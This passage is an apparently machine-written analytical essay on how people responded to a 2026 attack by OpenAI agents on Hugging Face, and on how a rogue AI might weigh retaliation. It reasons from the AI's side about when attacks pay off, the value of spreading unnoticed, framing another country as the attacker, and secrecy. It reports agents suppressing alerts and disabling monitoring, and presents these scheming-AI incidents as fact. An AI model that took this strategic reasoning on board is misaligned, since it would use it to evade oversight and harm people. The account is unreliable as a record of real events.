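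Fines can still hurt the AI indirectly. A developer that expects to be fined for the next break-in has a reason to monitor its agents, retrain them or cut off their internet access. If the AI thinks a fine is 50% likely, and that a fined developer is 40% likely to restrict it severely, it should put the chance of a severe restriction by that route at only 20%.

Governments can also act on a model directly. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Officials were therefore willing to restrict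 a model over what people might do with it, though they lifted the controls later that month and the models became available again.

Penalties on companies also give them a reason to keep quiet. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. A company that hides an attack can still retrain or shut down the AI responsible, but governments and other companies won't respond to an attack they don't know about. An AI that cares mainly about its own copies therefore gains little from secrecy, while one that hopes its successors will take over gains much more, because a general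 crackdown becomes less likely.

### When a warning shot leads to action

In 2026, AI safety researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more advanced general AI published a framework for judging whether a warning shot would work. They list eight conditions:

- Likely: the event has to be plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it has to come while people can still prevent something worse.
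- Visceral: it has to make a strong impression.
- Sudden: people have to experience it as a single moment, rather than getting used to it gradually.
- Unexpected: it has to surprise people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- Attribution: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it has to turn people against further AI development, rather than make them want more AI.
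- Response availability: a workable policy has to be ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

They set a high standard for success, looking for restrictions that would make a real difference to the risk of human extinction. But a single AI might be deterred by a response that only shut it down.

The framework was originally applied to pandemics, military AI and attacks on infrastructure, but not to the Hugging Face attack, which easily meets some of the conditions. It was a real event, and it happened while OpenAI could still turn the agents off. Many people were surprised to see hundreds of agents working together. Attribution was also unusually clear, because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible and published a detailed report.

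The Hugging Face attack was much less visceral. It killed nobody and left nobody without power or water. The researchers compare the Colonial Pipeline attack, which Americans remember because they queued for petrol, with a 2015 cyberattack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated and destructive, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world. The Hugging Face attack was closer to the Ukrainian one because it was technically alarming but remote from daily life.

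The attack also produced only a partial backlash. Sanders wanted to stop advanced AI, but most proposals aimed to make AI safer to use, and several politicians argued for building it faster than China. OpenAI's explanation that an unusual combination of conditions caused the attack also encourages people to blame the test rather than the technology. A response was ready within two days, when the kill-switch bill appeared, but nobody had assembled a majority for it.

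The researchers doubt that even a terrible event would provoke a strong response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. They could have stockpiled protective equipment, planned vaccine distribution, monitored wastewater for new diseases, and cleaned indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. An AI-assisted pandemic would also be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from, and a new virus might carry no sign that an AI had helped design it. The AI company's records could help, but the company might have deleted them or prefer to hide them. If people then used AI to develop a vaccine, the disaster might make AI more popular.

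Military AI poses a different problem because its successes are as visible as its dangers. Ukraine's armed forces credit robots with cutting their casualties by up to 30%, and people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers may well want more robots.

The eight conditions aren't independent. An attack that killed thousands would be visceral, and probably sudden and unexpected too. The chance of meeting all eight after a severe attack could therefore be much higher than the roughly 17% we'd get by giving each condition an independent 80% chance. An event can also fail one condition and still provoke a strong response.

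### Why the next response could be stronger

Nuclear accidents give some support to both sides. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors over the next few years, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. Rising costs also played a part, but the accident shows that an event that does little direct harm can contribute to decades of restraint.

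International action was harder to get. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because its effects stayed within one country. Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed much of Europe in 1986, led to two binding treaties within five months. This was partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted. AI has no comparable agency, so a crisis might leave governments trying to create one while the danger grew.

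David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues that people don't need a disaster before they act. He thinks concern has been growing for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could add to the pressure, and smaller events such as the Hugging Face attack draw attention. His main point is that most past disasters are misleading comparisons, because politicians could usually wait for them without risking their own lives, whereas a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them. He expects that politicians who understood this would treat advanced AI like a possible war with a rival power.

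Krueger's best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded by building the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it. The senators who feared falling behind China reasoned in much the same way, so taking a danger seriously may lead a government to race for control of it.

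Public opinion is better evidence for Krueger's view. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Politics was also changing, as Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and Lieu was about to join the House leadership. Trump had promised to veto Democratic legislation, but AI was one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agreed.

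The demand for action also doesn't depend entirely on what AI has done. In November, a series of email, air travel and banking outages added to worries about AI. Officials concluded that no cyberattack had caused the outages. An AI could therefore face a crackdown for something it didn't do. That possibility reduces its reason to behave, as Baliga and colleagues' model shows.

### Whether people could stop an AI that had spread

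RAND tested how American officials might respond to a much larger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had different participants, who played the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, some very senior, and the rest were analysts.

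In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, while other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they have not said what they want.

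The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought these plans were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

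Blaming the wrong attacker could therefore be worse than not responding. An AI that made its attack look Chinese might set the two countries against each other just when they needed to work together. Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

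Participants were much less sure that their actions would work. In every run, they questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and foreign companies had made many of them. An AI that had taken over a machine might also disable its off-switch, so some participants wanted switches physically built in. Participants wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far.

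That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, which has the AI spread around the world before anyone identifies it, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could do this in reality. The exercise also gave people two hours and no preparation, whereas a real government would have specialists and more time. But the delay in the scenario is realistic, since OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. An AI that started on 100 outside machines and doubled that number every day would be on 51,200 after nine days.

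A developer might also fail to notice what an AI was doing on the developer's own computers. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Three last resorts

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), looked at three drastic measures against an AI that had spread across the world and threatened a catastrophe. In principle, one country could carry out any of them alone and at short notice, but none looked reliable.

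The first is to release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about the paper, describes one version as "digital vermin", programs that modify themselves as they spread. This would probably do the least damage of the three. But people would have to build an AI capable of beating the rogue one and trust that they could control it, when the rogue AI may exist because they didn't know how to do that reliably.

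Shutting down large parts of the internet would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. One way would be to interfere with the protocols that connect separate networks. But the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible, according to 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site. A successful shutdown would do enormous economic damage. It would also leave the existing copies running, and people would have to find them without the internet.

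The most destructive measure is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States produced such a pulse in 1962 by exploding a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. From that height, the main pulse can reach only places within the explosion's line of sight, about 3% of the Earth's surface. Stopping an AI with copies on several continents would therefore take many explosions, and copies on protected hardware might survive. The pulses would also damage equipment that hospitals, water systems and emergency services need. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for the start of a war, and *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) lists nuclear retaliation among the dangers.

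These measures could hurt people more than the AI does, so a government would be reluctant to use them until it was sure that not using them would be worse.

### How an AI might weigh the response

A small attack can still be a bad bet for the AI even if people usually respond weakly. Suppose the AI's prospects are worth 100, and it expects a 90% chance that people trace the attack. If they do, it expects a mild response nine times out of ten, perhaps some extra monitoring, which would cost it 2. One time in ten, it expects a severe response that would cost it 80. Its expected loss is

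0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 80) ≈ 8.8

More than four fifths of that loss comes from the severe response, although it is unlikely. If a run of mild responses convinced the AI that the chance of a severe one was only 2%, its expected loss would fall to about 3.2. Each mild response therefore makes the next attack more attractive to the AI.

An AI that cared about its own survival could conclude from 2026 that retaliation is severe, because OpenAI shut down the research model and everything derived from it within days. Retaliation could seem weak to an AI that cared about AI development in general, since Congress passed nothing and work on more capable systems continued.

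An AI that makes people angrier can still be in less danger if it is harder to shut down. Suppose an AI on its developer's servers commits a serious theft. If there is a 50% chance that people want to shut it down and a 95% chance that they succeed if they try, it faces about a 48% chance of shutdown. Now suppose an AI spreads around the world and then kills thousands of people. The survivors would almost certainly want to shut it down, but if they had only a 10% chance of succeeding, its chance of shutdown would be about 10%. It would first have to spread unnoticed, though, because people who caught it spreading could respond while it was still weak.

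None of the 2026 incidents killed anyone, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to an attack that did. The response to a small attack can be a poor guide to the response to a large one. The United States did not retaliate militarily for al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, but it went to war less than a year later, after September 11. An AI that expected people to respond to a deadly attack as they did to the Hugging Face incident could underestimate the retaliation, as bin Laden did.
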